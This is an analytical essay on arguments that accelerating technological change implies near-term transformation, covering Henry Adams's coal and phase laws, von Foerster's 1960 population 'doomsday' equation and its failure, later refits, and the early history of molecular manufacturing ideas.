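# Exponential technological development and the compression of historical time as arguments for near-term transformative change

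## What the argument claims and what it needs to be true

The argument from accelerating technological change holds that technology advances ever faster, that the gaps between great changes in human life are shrinking, and that another such change must therefore be near. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea from the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal output, to the heads of present-day AI companies. Its best-known statement is *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a coming period of change so rapid that it would transform human life irreversibly, which he called the Singularity. He predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger of people with computers around 2045. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that remarks by Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,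 had renewed attention to the term.

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, among them accelerating change in general, a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and an "intelligence explosion" in which smart machines design smarter ones. Progress becomes infinite in only one of the nine, and Sandberg found few people, if any, who thought that plausible. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite is therefore correct, but it doesn't refute most versions of the argument.

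### The steps

Without its data, the argument comes down to this:

1. Some measure of progress accelerates.
2. The acceleration will continue.
3. So the next great change will take less time to arrive than the last one did.
4. So the next great change is near.

The measure in step 1 might be computing power per dollar, world population, economic output or a dated list of inventions. "Great change" also needs a definition, because otherwise any new gadget could count. A *transformative change* is one at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky uses a similar definition for AI in Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, with the industrial revolution as the most recent example.

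Step 3 is a claim of *time compression*, meaning that the same amount of change now takes, or will soon take, much less time than it once did. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents a recent version. It asks readers to imagine every development they would expect by 2125 at the last century's pace, then predicts that all of them will happen within ten years.

Steps 1 and 2 concern a measured quantity, while steps 3 and 4 concern how people live. To connect them, the argument needs the premise that a large enough change in the chosen measure brings a great change in people's lives. Proponents often leave this premise unstated, and it is not obviously true. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Ed Felten estimates that computing doubled every 18 months for about fifty years, which is 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. Over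 the same decades the world economy kept growing at a few percent a year. Someone who accepts the premise can reply that computing had not yet grown enough. That may be right, but then rapid growth is not sufficient by itself, and the argument also needs some account of how much growth is enough.

A separate *ordering claim* is that *substance synthesis* will arrive before the other transformations and enable them. Substance synthesis means making new drugs, proteins, materials and eventually atomically precise objects on demand. Either the ordering claim or the argument about speed could be right without the other.

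### Two curves

People use "ever faster" for three different things, and much of the argument's apparent strength comes from sliding between them.

A quantity can keep rising while its percentage growth rate falls. If it gains one unit a year, it sets a new record every year, but it takes one year to go from 1 to 2 and a hundred years to go from 100 to 200.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is *exponential growth*, and its *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double, is also constant. At 2% a year the doubling time is about 35 years, and at 3% about 23.

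In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

Two curves show how much the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth matters. Both start at 1 and reach 2 in year 50. The exponential is 2^(t/50) and the hyperbola is 100/(100 − t), where t is the year.

| Level | Year on the exponential | Year on the hyperbola |
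|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 |
| 8 | 150 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 200 | 93.75 |
| 1,024 | 500 | 99.9 |
| Infinity | never | 100 |

The exponential grows at about 1.4% a year throughout. The hyperbola starts at 1% a year and reaches 2% in year 50 and 16% in year 93.75. Its doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, and their total never exceeds 100 years, however many there are. The curve therefore has a *singularity date*, when it would reach infinity.

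For the first fifty years, though, the two curves never differ by more than about 6%, and the exponential is higher. An observer in year 50 whose records had errors of about 6% or more could not tell which curve the world was on, but only one of them implies a crisis within a lifetime.

Sandberg gives the general rule as X′ = gX^φ. Here X is the level of knowledge or technology, X′ is the amount it gains per year, g is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential and X always stays finite, but if φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbola in the table has φ = 2 and g = 0.01. The finite date can still be distant. With φ = 1.1 and the same initial growth of 1% a year, X takes 1,000 years to reach infinity.

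Doubling times can also shrink without producing such a date. Suppose successive doublings took 50 years, then 25, then 16.7, then 12.5, that is, 50 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Their sum would still grow without limit, so the curve would never reach infinity. This intermediate kind of growth is called double exponential. Sandberg reports a discussion in which Kurzweil leaned towards it, partly because infinite information seemed so unlikely.

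When a growth curve does have a singularity date, as with the hyperbola that the physicist Heinz von Foerster fitted to world population in 1960, the curve must fail by that date at the latest. Sandberg compares the singularity to the infinities in theories of gravity, which physicists read as the point where the theory stops applying. A new kind of growth, a slowdown or a collapse could replace the fitted trend by then, and the equation can't be used to predict which.

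### Why an exponential has no knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, shortly before it turns explosive. The physicist Theodore Modis pointed out that exponentials have no such stage. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he observed that the apparent knee moves when the chart's vertical scale changes, and that on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the curve is a straight line.

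The exponential in the table illustrates this. On a chart that ends in year 200, the curve climbs steeply towards 16 at the right-hand edge, and growth seems to take off around year 200. If the chart extends to year 400, the top of the scale becomes 256, and year 200 sits at 6% of the height, in what looks like a long flat stretch. The curve has the same shape from every point on it, so its shape is no evidence that any particular date is a turning point. An observer in any century would have had the same impression of standing at the turn.

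In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) concedes that the curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He bases his expectation of rapid change instead on the suggestion that AI could do a decade of AI research in a year or a month. That is a claim about a rising growth rate, and it depends on different evidence.

Even a plain exponential compresses time if change is measured in absolute amounts. The exponential above takes 50 years to go from 1 to 2, then 29 to reach 3 and 21 to reach 4. It gains 8 units between years 150 and 200, more than the 7 it gained in the first 150 years. But the same holds for every doubling on every exponential, so it doesn't show that the present is special. If change is measured in ratios instead, so that each great change requires the level to multiply by the same factor, great changes arrive at even intervals and step 3 is false.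 Nobody has a natural unit for amounts of historical change, and people who count by intuition tend to get the answer they expected.

Kurzweil's most vivid example depends on the absolute amount of work remaining. In a debate about molecular manufacturing, the building of devices molecule by molecule, a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil accepted that a hundred years of work remained at the current pace, but argued that the pace doubles every decade, so the work would take 25 calendar years. The sum works if one assigns each decade the speed reached at its end: ten years at double speed make 20 years of progress, ten at quadruple speed make 40, and five at eight times the speed make the last 40. A smooth doubling gives about 30 years, which barely weakens his point. More importantly, the date comes from the estimate of the remaining work,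 which the exponential only converts into calendar years. Someone in 1900 who believed in the same ten-year doubling could have done the same sum for any task that then looked a century away.

### Thresholds

An exponential trend can therefore support a claim about "soon" if it is approaching a level that there is independent reason to think important. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (2005) made this form of the argument in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. He asked what would follow if computing kept improving exponentially for a few more decades, and answered that the result would be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. The argument doesn't require the doubling time to shrink, because the time left is the number of remaining doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

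In this form of the argument, an error in the threshold shifts the forecast date less when the curve grows faster. If the true threshold is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the curve needs 3.3 more doublings to reach it. That adds five years to the forecast with an 18-month doubling time, and 166 years with the 50-year doubling time in the table. A forecaster working from computer hardware can therefore be badly wrong about how much hardware a mind requires and still get the date roughly right.

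Rapid progress leads to transformative change only if crossing the threshold has that effect. A machine might match the brain in raw computation and still lack something else that intelligence requires. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom held that the transformation of humanity depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible. He thought both conditions likely but neither guaranteed. The second depends on the nature of minds and machines, so it can't be established by extrapolating trends.

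### Whether the trend lasts

Step 2 draws the most familiar objection, that exponentials do not last. Modis argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which growth depends on both how far the process has already grown and how far it remains from a ceiling. Early on, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. By Modis's calculation, the two do not differ by 15% until the process has reached 13% of its ceiling, which leaves room for about a sevenfold increase, or a little under three doublings. Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but holds that a new one takes over each time, so growth across the succession stays exponential.

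Neither side can settle this from the shape of the curve so far. In 2005, Modis used an S-curve to forecast that internet use in the United States would level off at about 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put use at around 92% and still rising. The same disagreement occurs over AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported exponential growth in AI capabilities since 2019, while *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* fitted an S-curve to METR's data and placed the inflection point, after which growth slows, in the past.

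Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post, accepts that every exponential ends but argues that it need not end when somebody happens to analyse it. One of its examples is a forecast of flattening AI progress from early 2026 that the next model release proved wrong. For someone who knows nothing about a trend's causes, the post recommends Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. The chance that a trend of age a survives another x years is then a/(a + x), so a seven-year-old AI trend has a 22% chance of breaking within two years. The rule is a reasonable default, but anyone who understands what drives the trend should rely on that knowledge instead.

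Steady growth cannot go on for ever either. Karnofsky calculates in Cold Takes that at 2% a year the world economy would, in 8,200 years, be so large that every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. He concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode or collapse. That is true, but it gives no reason to expect the change in this century rather than in one of the next fifty. His case for urgency depends instead on the claim that growth has accelerated over thousands of years, even though it has been fairly steady for the last few generations. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made the same point in a comment under Felten's post, disputing Felten's statement that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially. Christiano pointed out that population growth was once 0.001% a year, then rose to 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. A chart that begins in 1950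 can therefore show a constant growth rate while one that begins in 5000 BC shows a rising rate, even if both use the same data.

Adams's version gave 2025 as its outer limit, and that year has passed, so at least part of the argument can now be checked. For each version, we need to establish what its author measured, whether the doubling time of that measure shrank or only its level rose, and, where change really was fast, whether a transformation of human life accompanied it.

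## 1904 to 1960: the first curves that gave a date, and what happened when the dates came

Henry Adams wanted history to have a law as definite as the laws of mechanics, so he needed something to measure. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, he chose coal. He estimated that the useful power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of that increase came from better engines, since by his figures the power obtained from each ton had tripled or quadrupled over the same period. The tonnage therefore grew only about 16 to 21 times, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

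Adams thought that many other measures would show nearly the same ten-year doubling, and offered ocean steamers as the easiest. In 1905 a traveller could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving that every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams called accurate enough for his purposes. But he didn't compare the figure with the engine of any ship from 1835, so the calculation only restates the rate he had assumed.

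Adams knew how much of this was guesswork, and began the chapter with the warning that "Images are not arguments". He extended the ten-year doubling time back to 1820. For the eighteenth century he assumed a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, and added that the exact period mattered little. The coal figures alone show ordinary exponential growth. The doubling time shrinks only because of his guess about the eighteenth century, for which he had no series of figures.

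From this he predicted that if progress kept the pace it had held since 1800, Americans alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power" and would think in complexities that nobody earlier could have imagined. The claim about power can be roughly tested, unlike the one about complexity. Another century of ten-year doublings would have multiplied the world's useful power by about a thousand. World energy use rose by a factor closer to ten in the twentieth century. Useful power grew by more than that because machines became more efficient, but nowhere near a thousandfold.

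Adams had heard the objection that such a rate could not last. Two generations of thinkers, among them the philosopher John Stuart Mill, had expected a stationary period to follow the explosion of new power. Adams thought the discovery of radium had proved them wrong by showing that every atom held energy and that the supply was inexhaustible. He was right that atoms hold a great deal of energy, but his argument depended on the rate of use continuing to double, which a large supply does not ensure.

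### The square-root rule

Adams gave no year for a crisis in the 1904 chapter, but he supplied one in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he finished on 1 January 1909 that appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He took the word "phase" from the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs, whose phase rule concerns the conditions under which ice, water and steam can exist together. Adams proposed that human thought also passes through phases and changes abruptly from one to the next. A Religious Phase had lasted from the beginnings of humanity to about 1600, and a Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to about 1900. An Electric Phase would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists of the time thought filled space.

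Adams needed a rule of acceleration to calculate how long the coming phases would last. He first tried gravity, using the comet of 1843, which fell almost straight toward the sun and swung round it within hours. But even the comet accelerated too slowly. By his reckoning, society commanded a thousand times more force in 1900 than in 1800, or ten doublings, and no falling body had sped up like that. He then turned to what he called the electric law of squares, by which the average speed of each phase is the square of the previous phase's average speed. If one phase moves at 6, the next moves at 36 and the one after at 1,296.

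The lengths run the other way, each phase lasting the square root of the number of years that the previous one lasted:

1. The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
2. The Religious Phase before it therefore lasted 300 squared, or 90,000 years.
3. The Electric Phase will last the square root of 300, which Adams gave as about 17.5 years (it is 17.3), and will end in 1917.
4. The Ethereal Phase will last the square root of 17.5, about four years, and will bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

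Adams allowed that a physicist might extend the Mechanical Phase by fifty or a hundred years. He wrote that with the extra century, the last phase would run until about 2025. He also thought a physicist might say the Mechanical Phase had ended by about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but he didn't work out that case. The table includes that calculation along with the others.

| Mechanical Phase ends | Its length in years | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Series ends |
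|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 270 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1890 |
| 1900 | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 1950 | 350 | 18.7 | 4.3 | 1973 |
| 2000 | 400 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 2024 |

Adams called the effect of the extra hundred years negligible. That is true of the length of the last phase, which grows by about four months, but the final date moves by 103 years. The series finishes 20 to 25 years after whatever year one picks for the end of the Mechanical Phase, so the predicted date depends almost entirely on that choice. If the phase ended in 1870, which Adams himself found plausible, the series would have finished nineteen years before he completed the essay.

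A worse problem is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit, so the rule can't be a law of nature. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or five years. The Electric Phase would then have ended in 1905 and the Ethereal Phase later the same year. If the unit is the decade, the series ends in 1978.

The rule also has no end point. After the four-year phase, it gives phases of two years, 1.4 years, 1.2 years and so on indefinitely, with their lengths approaching one year. The series stops in 1921 only because Adams had no further phases to name.

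Both of his dates have now passed. His predictions were vague enough to fit almost any outcome. He wrote that thought might settle into an indefinitely long stationary period, or that it might harness the forces of the molecule, the atom and the electron at no cost, with consequences as surprising as a worm's change into a butterfly. The date of 2025 fell during a period of rapid progress in AI, but that doesn't support the rule, since a different guess about the Mechanical Phase would have produced a different year. Later writers kept the form of his argument, a list of ages in which each is much shorter than the one before. They filled it with dated milestones, and some of their series converge on similar years.

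### Von Neumann's remark

The word "singularity" came into the subject through a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. The two had discussed the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

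That sentence is the only record of the conversation. It is Ulam's paraphrase, not a quotation, and it doesn't make clear which of the two men chose the phrase. It gives no quantity or date and doesn't mention thinking machines.

The phrase "essential singularity" has an exact meaning in mathematics. Near a *pole*, a function grows towards infinity, as the hyperbola 100/(100 − t) does near year 100. Near an *essential singularity*, a function takes almost every possible value, however close one comes, and approaches no limit, not even infinity. If the two mathematicians meant the term strictly, they were describing a point past which extrapolation fails, and were not suggesting that anything would become infinite. That reading fits the rest of the sentence, but it relies heavily on one adjective, "essential", in a recollection.

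Von Neumann's record as a forecaster is mixed, so it doesn't settle how seriously to take the remark either. Ulam found most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War amazingly correct. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come.

### The doomsday equation

*Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960, combined a quantity, a mechanism and a date. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. All three worked in the department of electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

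They began from the simplest account of a population. Let N be the number of people and a the growth rate, which is births minus deaths per person per year. Then

dN/dt = aN.

If the per-capita growth rate a is constant, the population N grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and attract predators. This produces an S-curve, which fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

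Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed that people are different because they communicate. Here they borrowed the language of game theory, one of von Neumann's inventions. Creatures that can't communicate play against one another, and one's gain is roughly another's loss. Creatures that can communicate may form coalitions, until the whole population acts like a single player whose only opponent is nature. A bigger coalition is more versatile, copes better with hazards and can improve its living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with numbers. They offered this as a tentative hypothesis and gave it a simple form:

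a = a₀N^(1/k),

where a₀ and k are constants to find from the data. If k is large, the growth rate hardly responds to numbers. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles the growth rate.

The rest is calculus. Substituting the hypothesis into the first equation gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k).

Collecting N on one side and integrating gives

kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t),

where t₀ is the date at which the left side reaches zero, which happens only if N is infinite. The authors called t₀ "doomsday". Writing τ (tau) for the time left, t₀ − t, and solving for N,

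N = K/τ^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k.

The economist Michael Kremer later built a similar feedback, in which more people have more ideas, into a model of economic history.

To find the constants they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another, and left the 1958 figure out of the calculation. The best fit was

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years,
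- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹,
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009.

The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a plain hyperbola, with population equal to about 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In Sandberg's general notation for growth, φ is 1 + 1/k, or 2.01.

A population with τ years left will have doubled when the time left has shrunk to τ × 2^(−1/k), so the doubling time is τ × (1 − 2^(−1/k)). With k = 0.990, this is 0.50τ, half the time remaining. The paper gives 0.445τ, which doesn't follow from its formula and must be a slip. The correct figure gives a doubling time of about 34 years in 1960, five and a half years at the start of 2016, and five months at the end of 2025.

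They had two arguments for trusting the date. One was that earlier rulers could have predicted doomsday with the same equation and the evidence of their day, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they put their own margin at about ten years. The margins shrank mainly because the date drew nearer. Charlemagne had about 1,200 years to go, Elizabeth a little over 400 and Napoleon a little over 200, so every margin, including the one from 1960, was between about an eighth and a quarter of the time then left.

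Their other argument was that they needed to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation. That is right in years, since 69 years is about 4% of two millennia, but it is badly misleading in doublings. On the fitted curve, population doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. Four of those later doublings occur in the 65 years before the start of 2023.

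The paper noted that extrapolating backwards also gave odd results. The formula puts 200,000 people on Earth a million years ago, but it places the first human being 200 billion years ago, several times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. The paper explained that its assumption of communication between people loses its meaning so far back. By the same reasoning, the formula will also stop working in the future if the mechanism behind it disappears.

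### Births, deaths and the demographers

The article started a dispute in the pages of *Science*. Umpleby's list in *Papers on World Population* includes two batches of letters from 1961 and a further reply by von Foerster's group in 1962, titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The critics included the demographer Ansley Coale, to whom the group replied in June 1961. A projection works out what follows from assumed birth and death rates, while a forecast is a claim about what will happen. The doomsday article had something of both, since its subtitle was conditional but its text predicted the date to within ten years.

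Demographers and natural scientists disagreed partly about what drives population. Demographers worked with fertility and mortality. The natural scientists added people's ability to communicate and so to enlarge their resources, and they were more willing to fit one equation to all of recorded history. Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, also describes antagonism between demographers and the scientists who blamed population growth for environmental damage. Von Foerster's group was not typical of these scientists, because it expected technology to keep feeding everyone.

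Treating births and deaths separately shows a limit on growth that the single equation leaves out. The growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate, and the death rate can't go below zero. The highest recorded birth rates for large populations are around 50 per 1,000 people a year, so even if nobody died, such a population could grow by only about 5% a year. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which passes 5% in 2007 and 10% in 2017. The curve therefore had to fail about twenty years before doomsday, even with unlimited food and space. Two thousand years of population totals couldn't have shown this limit, because growth had always been far below it.

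### On schedule for thirty years

The formula fit the recorded population well for a while. The next table compares the two at the start of each year, in billions of people. The recorded figures for 1650, 1850 and 1950 come from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997).

| Year | Formula | Record | Doubling time on the formula, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 190 |
| 1850 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 89 |
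| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 39 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 34 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 26 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 20 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 14 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.0 | 1.9 |

In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science*, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby, who compiled the list, titled his own contribution "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table shows that the population was ahead of the formula in both years, by about 12% in 1975 and 7% in 1987. Few social forecasts made in 1960 can have looked so good 25 years later, and anyone who judged the equation by its results would have had reason to trust it.

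Between 1960 and 1975, recorded world population rose by about a third while the formula's figure rose by 29%, so population was growing faster than the formula predicted. Between 1975 and 1987, recorded population rose by a quarter and the formula's figure by 30%. Population was now growing more slowly than predicted, though it was still above the formula's figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that world population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the article proposing the formula appeared. The formula needed the growth rate to keep rising, but the rate was falling for most of the period in which the formula seemed to succeed.

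The historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek that the formula lost its accuracy around 1993 (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). At about that time the formula was briefly almost exactly right, because the actual population had been higher than the formula's total and was about to become lower. Seven years later the formula was 13% too high, and by the start of 2023 it gave nearly six times the actual population. Anyone checking totals would have noticed the failure in the late 1990s, some twenty years after growth rates could have shown it was coming.

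### Why the curve broke

Population growth sped up in the mid-twentieth century because medicine, sanitation and better food production cut death rates quickly while birth rates stayed high. Birth rates then fell too. Shendruk puts the present global birth rate at roughly half that of 1960. Nater reported in *Experts* in March 2026 that two-thirds of the world's people live in countries where fertility is below 2.1 births per woman, the level at which a population replaces itself. According to *Discover*, the demographer Wolfgang Lutz concluded in 1997 that world population might reach 10.6 billion within 80 years but would probably never double again.

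Scholars still argue about what brought births down. Possible causes include economic development, women's education and paid work, lower infant mortality, the move to cities, and family planning programmes, including national ones in India and China. Alarm about population growth moved governments and campaigners to act, and this may explain part of the decline, in which case forecasts like von Foerster's helped prevent the outcome they predicted.

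Whatever the mix of causes, the 1960 model failed in its assumption that better living conditions make the population grow faster. The paper treated the growth rate as reflecting, in a sense, the standard of living. For most of history this was reasonable, because a better-fed population lost fewer children. In the second half of the twentieth century, population and living standards both kept rising, but richer and better-educated parents chose smaller families, so higher living standards now slowed population growth. The model's other assumption, that more people who can communicate make a more capable society with better living conditions, may still have held.

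The curve fit two thousand years of data well, but it stopped fitting less than fifty years later. The fit reflected what happens while a certain mechanism operates and gave no information about how long the mechanism would last.

The failure refutes the idea that population was heading for a singularity, but not the idea that larger societies make faster technical progress. Economists later kept the second idea when they rebuilt the argument around output instead of population.

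### The date arrives

On 13 November 2026 the world had a little over 8 billion people, and many governments were worried about low birth rates. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day had been a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. He pointed to the article's own margin of error, which was five and a half years. The central estimate, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but the margin gives a range from 2021 to 2032. Population has come nowhere near a singularity in the part of that range that has passed, and nothing suggests that it will in the rest.

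Cohen explained the failure by saying that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the article's last section discusses it. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism for controlling population much as a thermostat controls temperature. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They mentioned taxes on larger families as one suggested method, and expected the task to be extraordinarily difficult. The birth rate has since roughly halved, in many countries without such a tax.

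The economist Javier Birchenall marked the anniversary in *Science* with "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Luis Rocha, who had known von Foerster and discussed the equation with him, objected in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026). He credits Birchenall with recovering the model's innovation, early successes and eventual failure, but thinks he missed the joke, because von Foerster never expected a singularity in 2026. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that a stationary model of population was hopeless and to press people to act before the planet's limits forced them to. Rocha also argues that induction from past data will fail in complex systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

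Rocha is right on the narrow question, and evidence from the time supports him. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe people would multiply to infinity within 66 years, and that he was using the equation to warn of the trouble ahead for any population whose growth keeps accelerating. The paper itself says that its readers' great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "will be squeezed to death", which does not read like a literal forecast.

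The larger point fits the article less well. If the group had thought induction from the past was bound to fail, it would hardly have written that the principle of "adequate technology", which had held for a hundred generations, could be expected with considerable confidence to hold for at least three more, or spent two years defending the equation. The article is most fairly read as a conditional forecast that population will stay on this curve unless people deliberately slow its growth. Its confidence about food has held up well, since the world now feeds far more people than in 1960. It was wrong about the condition, because growth began to slow within a few years, sooner and with less central control than the authors thought possible.

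### Fitting the curve again

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, has since repeated the exercise with 12,000 years of data. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots one divided by the population. On such a chart, a hyperbola becomes a straight line sloping down to zero, and the year in which it would reach zero is the singularity date. A departure from hyperbolic growth appears as a bend, which is much easier to see than a change in an already steep curve.

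Yakovenko found that no single hyperbola fits population growth across history. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. From then until about 1700, it grew faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1700, the yearly increase became about four times as large, and population moved to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. If the earlier curve had continued, there would now be about 0.8 billion people instead of 8 billion.

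Richard Fowler, a physicist at the University of Oklahoma, had worked with a similar equation four decades earlier. In *Binary Population Growth Processes*, Fowler (1983) made the yearly increase depend on the square of population, as in hyperbolic growth, and also treated special cases in which changes had occurred over history.

Yakovenko's results undercut the most impressive feature of the 1960 article, its agreement with two thousand years of population estimates. If he is right, von Foerster's group fitted one curve to two different growth regimes, and the date depended almost entirely on the later one. A forecaster in 1650 with perfect data and the right equation would have named a date more than a thousand years too late. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years, though estimates of early population are rough enough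 to be consistent with both.

The singularity date is also less certain than the near agreement between 2026 and 2030 suggests. Yakovenko cites work by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used population data up to 2000 and tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as possible dates. The best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. A small change in the assumed exponent therefore moves the date by a decade, and the scatter in the data makes it hard to choose between the three dates.

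Yakovenko dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 2000, which is too late. With his own constants, the pure hyperbola gives a population of about 8.8 billion for that year, but the actual population was 6.1 billion. Growth must have begun to depart from the hyperbola decades earlier, as the falling growth rate also indicates.

For the period after the bend, he replaces the time left, τ, with √(τ² + 32²). The extra term makes almost no difference far from 2030, but near that date it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines as a mirror image of its rise. Physicists use the same device for curves that approach each other but don't cross, though nobody has shown that births and deaths behave this way. The formula puts the peak at the old singularity date by construction and doesn't account for why people have fewer children.

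Yakovenko's peak of 8.23 billion already looks too low. The World Bank series he used put the population at 8.062 billion in 2023, only 2% below that peak, and it was still growing by a little under 1% a year. At that rate it would pass the peak in about 2026. Lutz, who worked from births and deaths, allowed for growth to 10.6 billion over a period that runs into the 2070s. If population is still rising in the early 2030s, Yakovenko's curve will have failed too, for much the same reason as the one it replaced.

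## 1959 to 2005: why making new substances was expected to come first

Adams and von Foerster tried to predict when a great change would come. The claim that making new substances will come first is about the order of changes. No single text gives the whole argument. Parts of it appear in a physicist's lecture, an engineer's paper and popular book, an inventor's timetable and a philosopher's manifesto, which don't all propose the same order.

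### Where the claim comes from

In an after-dinner talk to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), the physicist Richard Feynman asked what would happen if people could arrange atoms one by one, leaving aside chemically unstable arrangements. He saw no physical law against it. One of his methods used mechanical hands that copy an operator's movements at a quarter of the scale. These hands would make and operate a still smaller set, and the process would repeat. Six steps would reduce a lathe to about 1/4,000 of its original scale and, if every set made ten copies of the next, produce a million lathes. A billion lathes of that size would need less than 2% of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman also described a friend's idea for a mechanical surgeon that a patient could swallow and that would travel to the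 heart to cut away a faulty valve.

Feynman didn't set out an order of technologies in his 1959 lecture, but his remarks on computers put fine-scale manufacturing before machine intelligence. He thought that computers with millions of times as many elements could make judgments, but that such a machine might be the size of the Pentagon if built with the parts then available. He also imagined a physicist who could make any molecule a chemist wrote down by putting each atom in its place. But he expected chemists to have learned to synthesise anything by their own methods before his devices worked, "so that this will really be useless". According to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists, and the nanotechnology initiative*, the scientific literature hardly mentioned the lecture until the 1980s.

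By then K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had proposed working up from molecules instead of down from lathes. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, set out a path with four steps:

1. Design new proteins and have bacteria make them from synthetic genes.
2. Shape the proteins so that they join up by themselves in solution, as the fifty or more proteins of a ribosome do. (The ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins.) The result is a molecular machine that can hold and position reactive molecules.
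3. Use the protein machines to build a second generation from stiffer, densely bonded materials that need not work in water.
4. Use the second generation to build materials and devices to complex atomic specifications.

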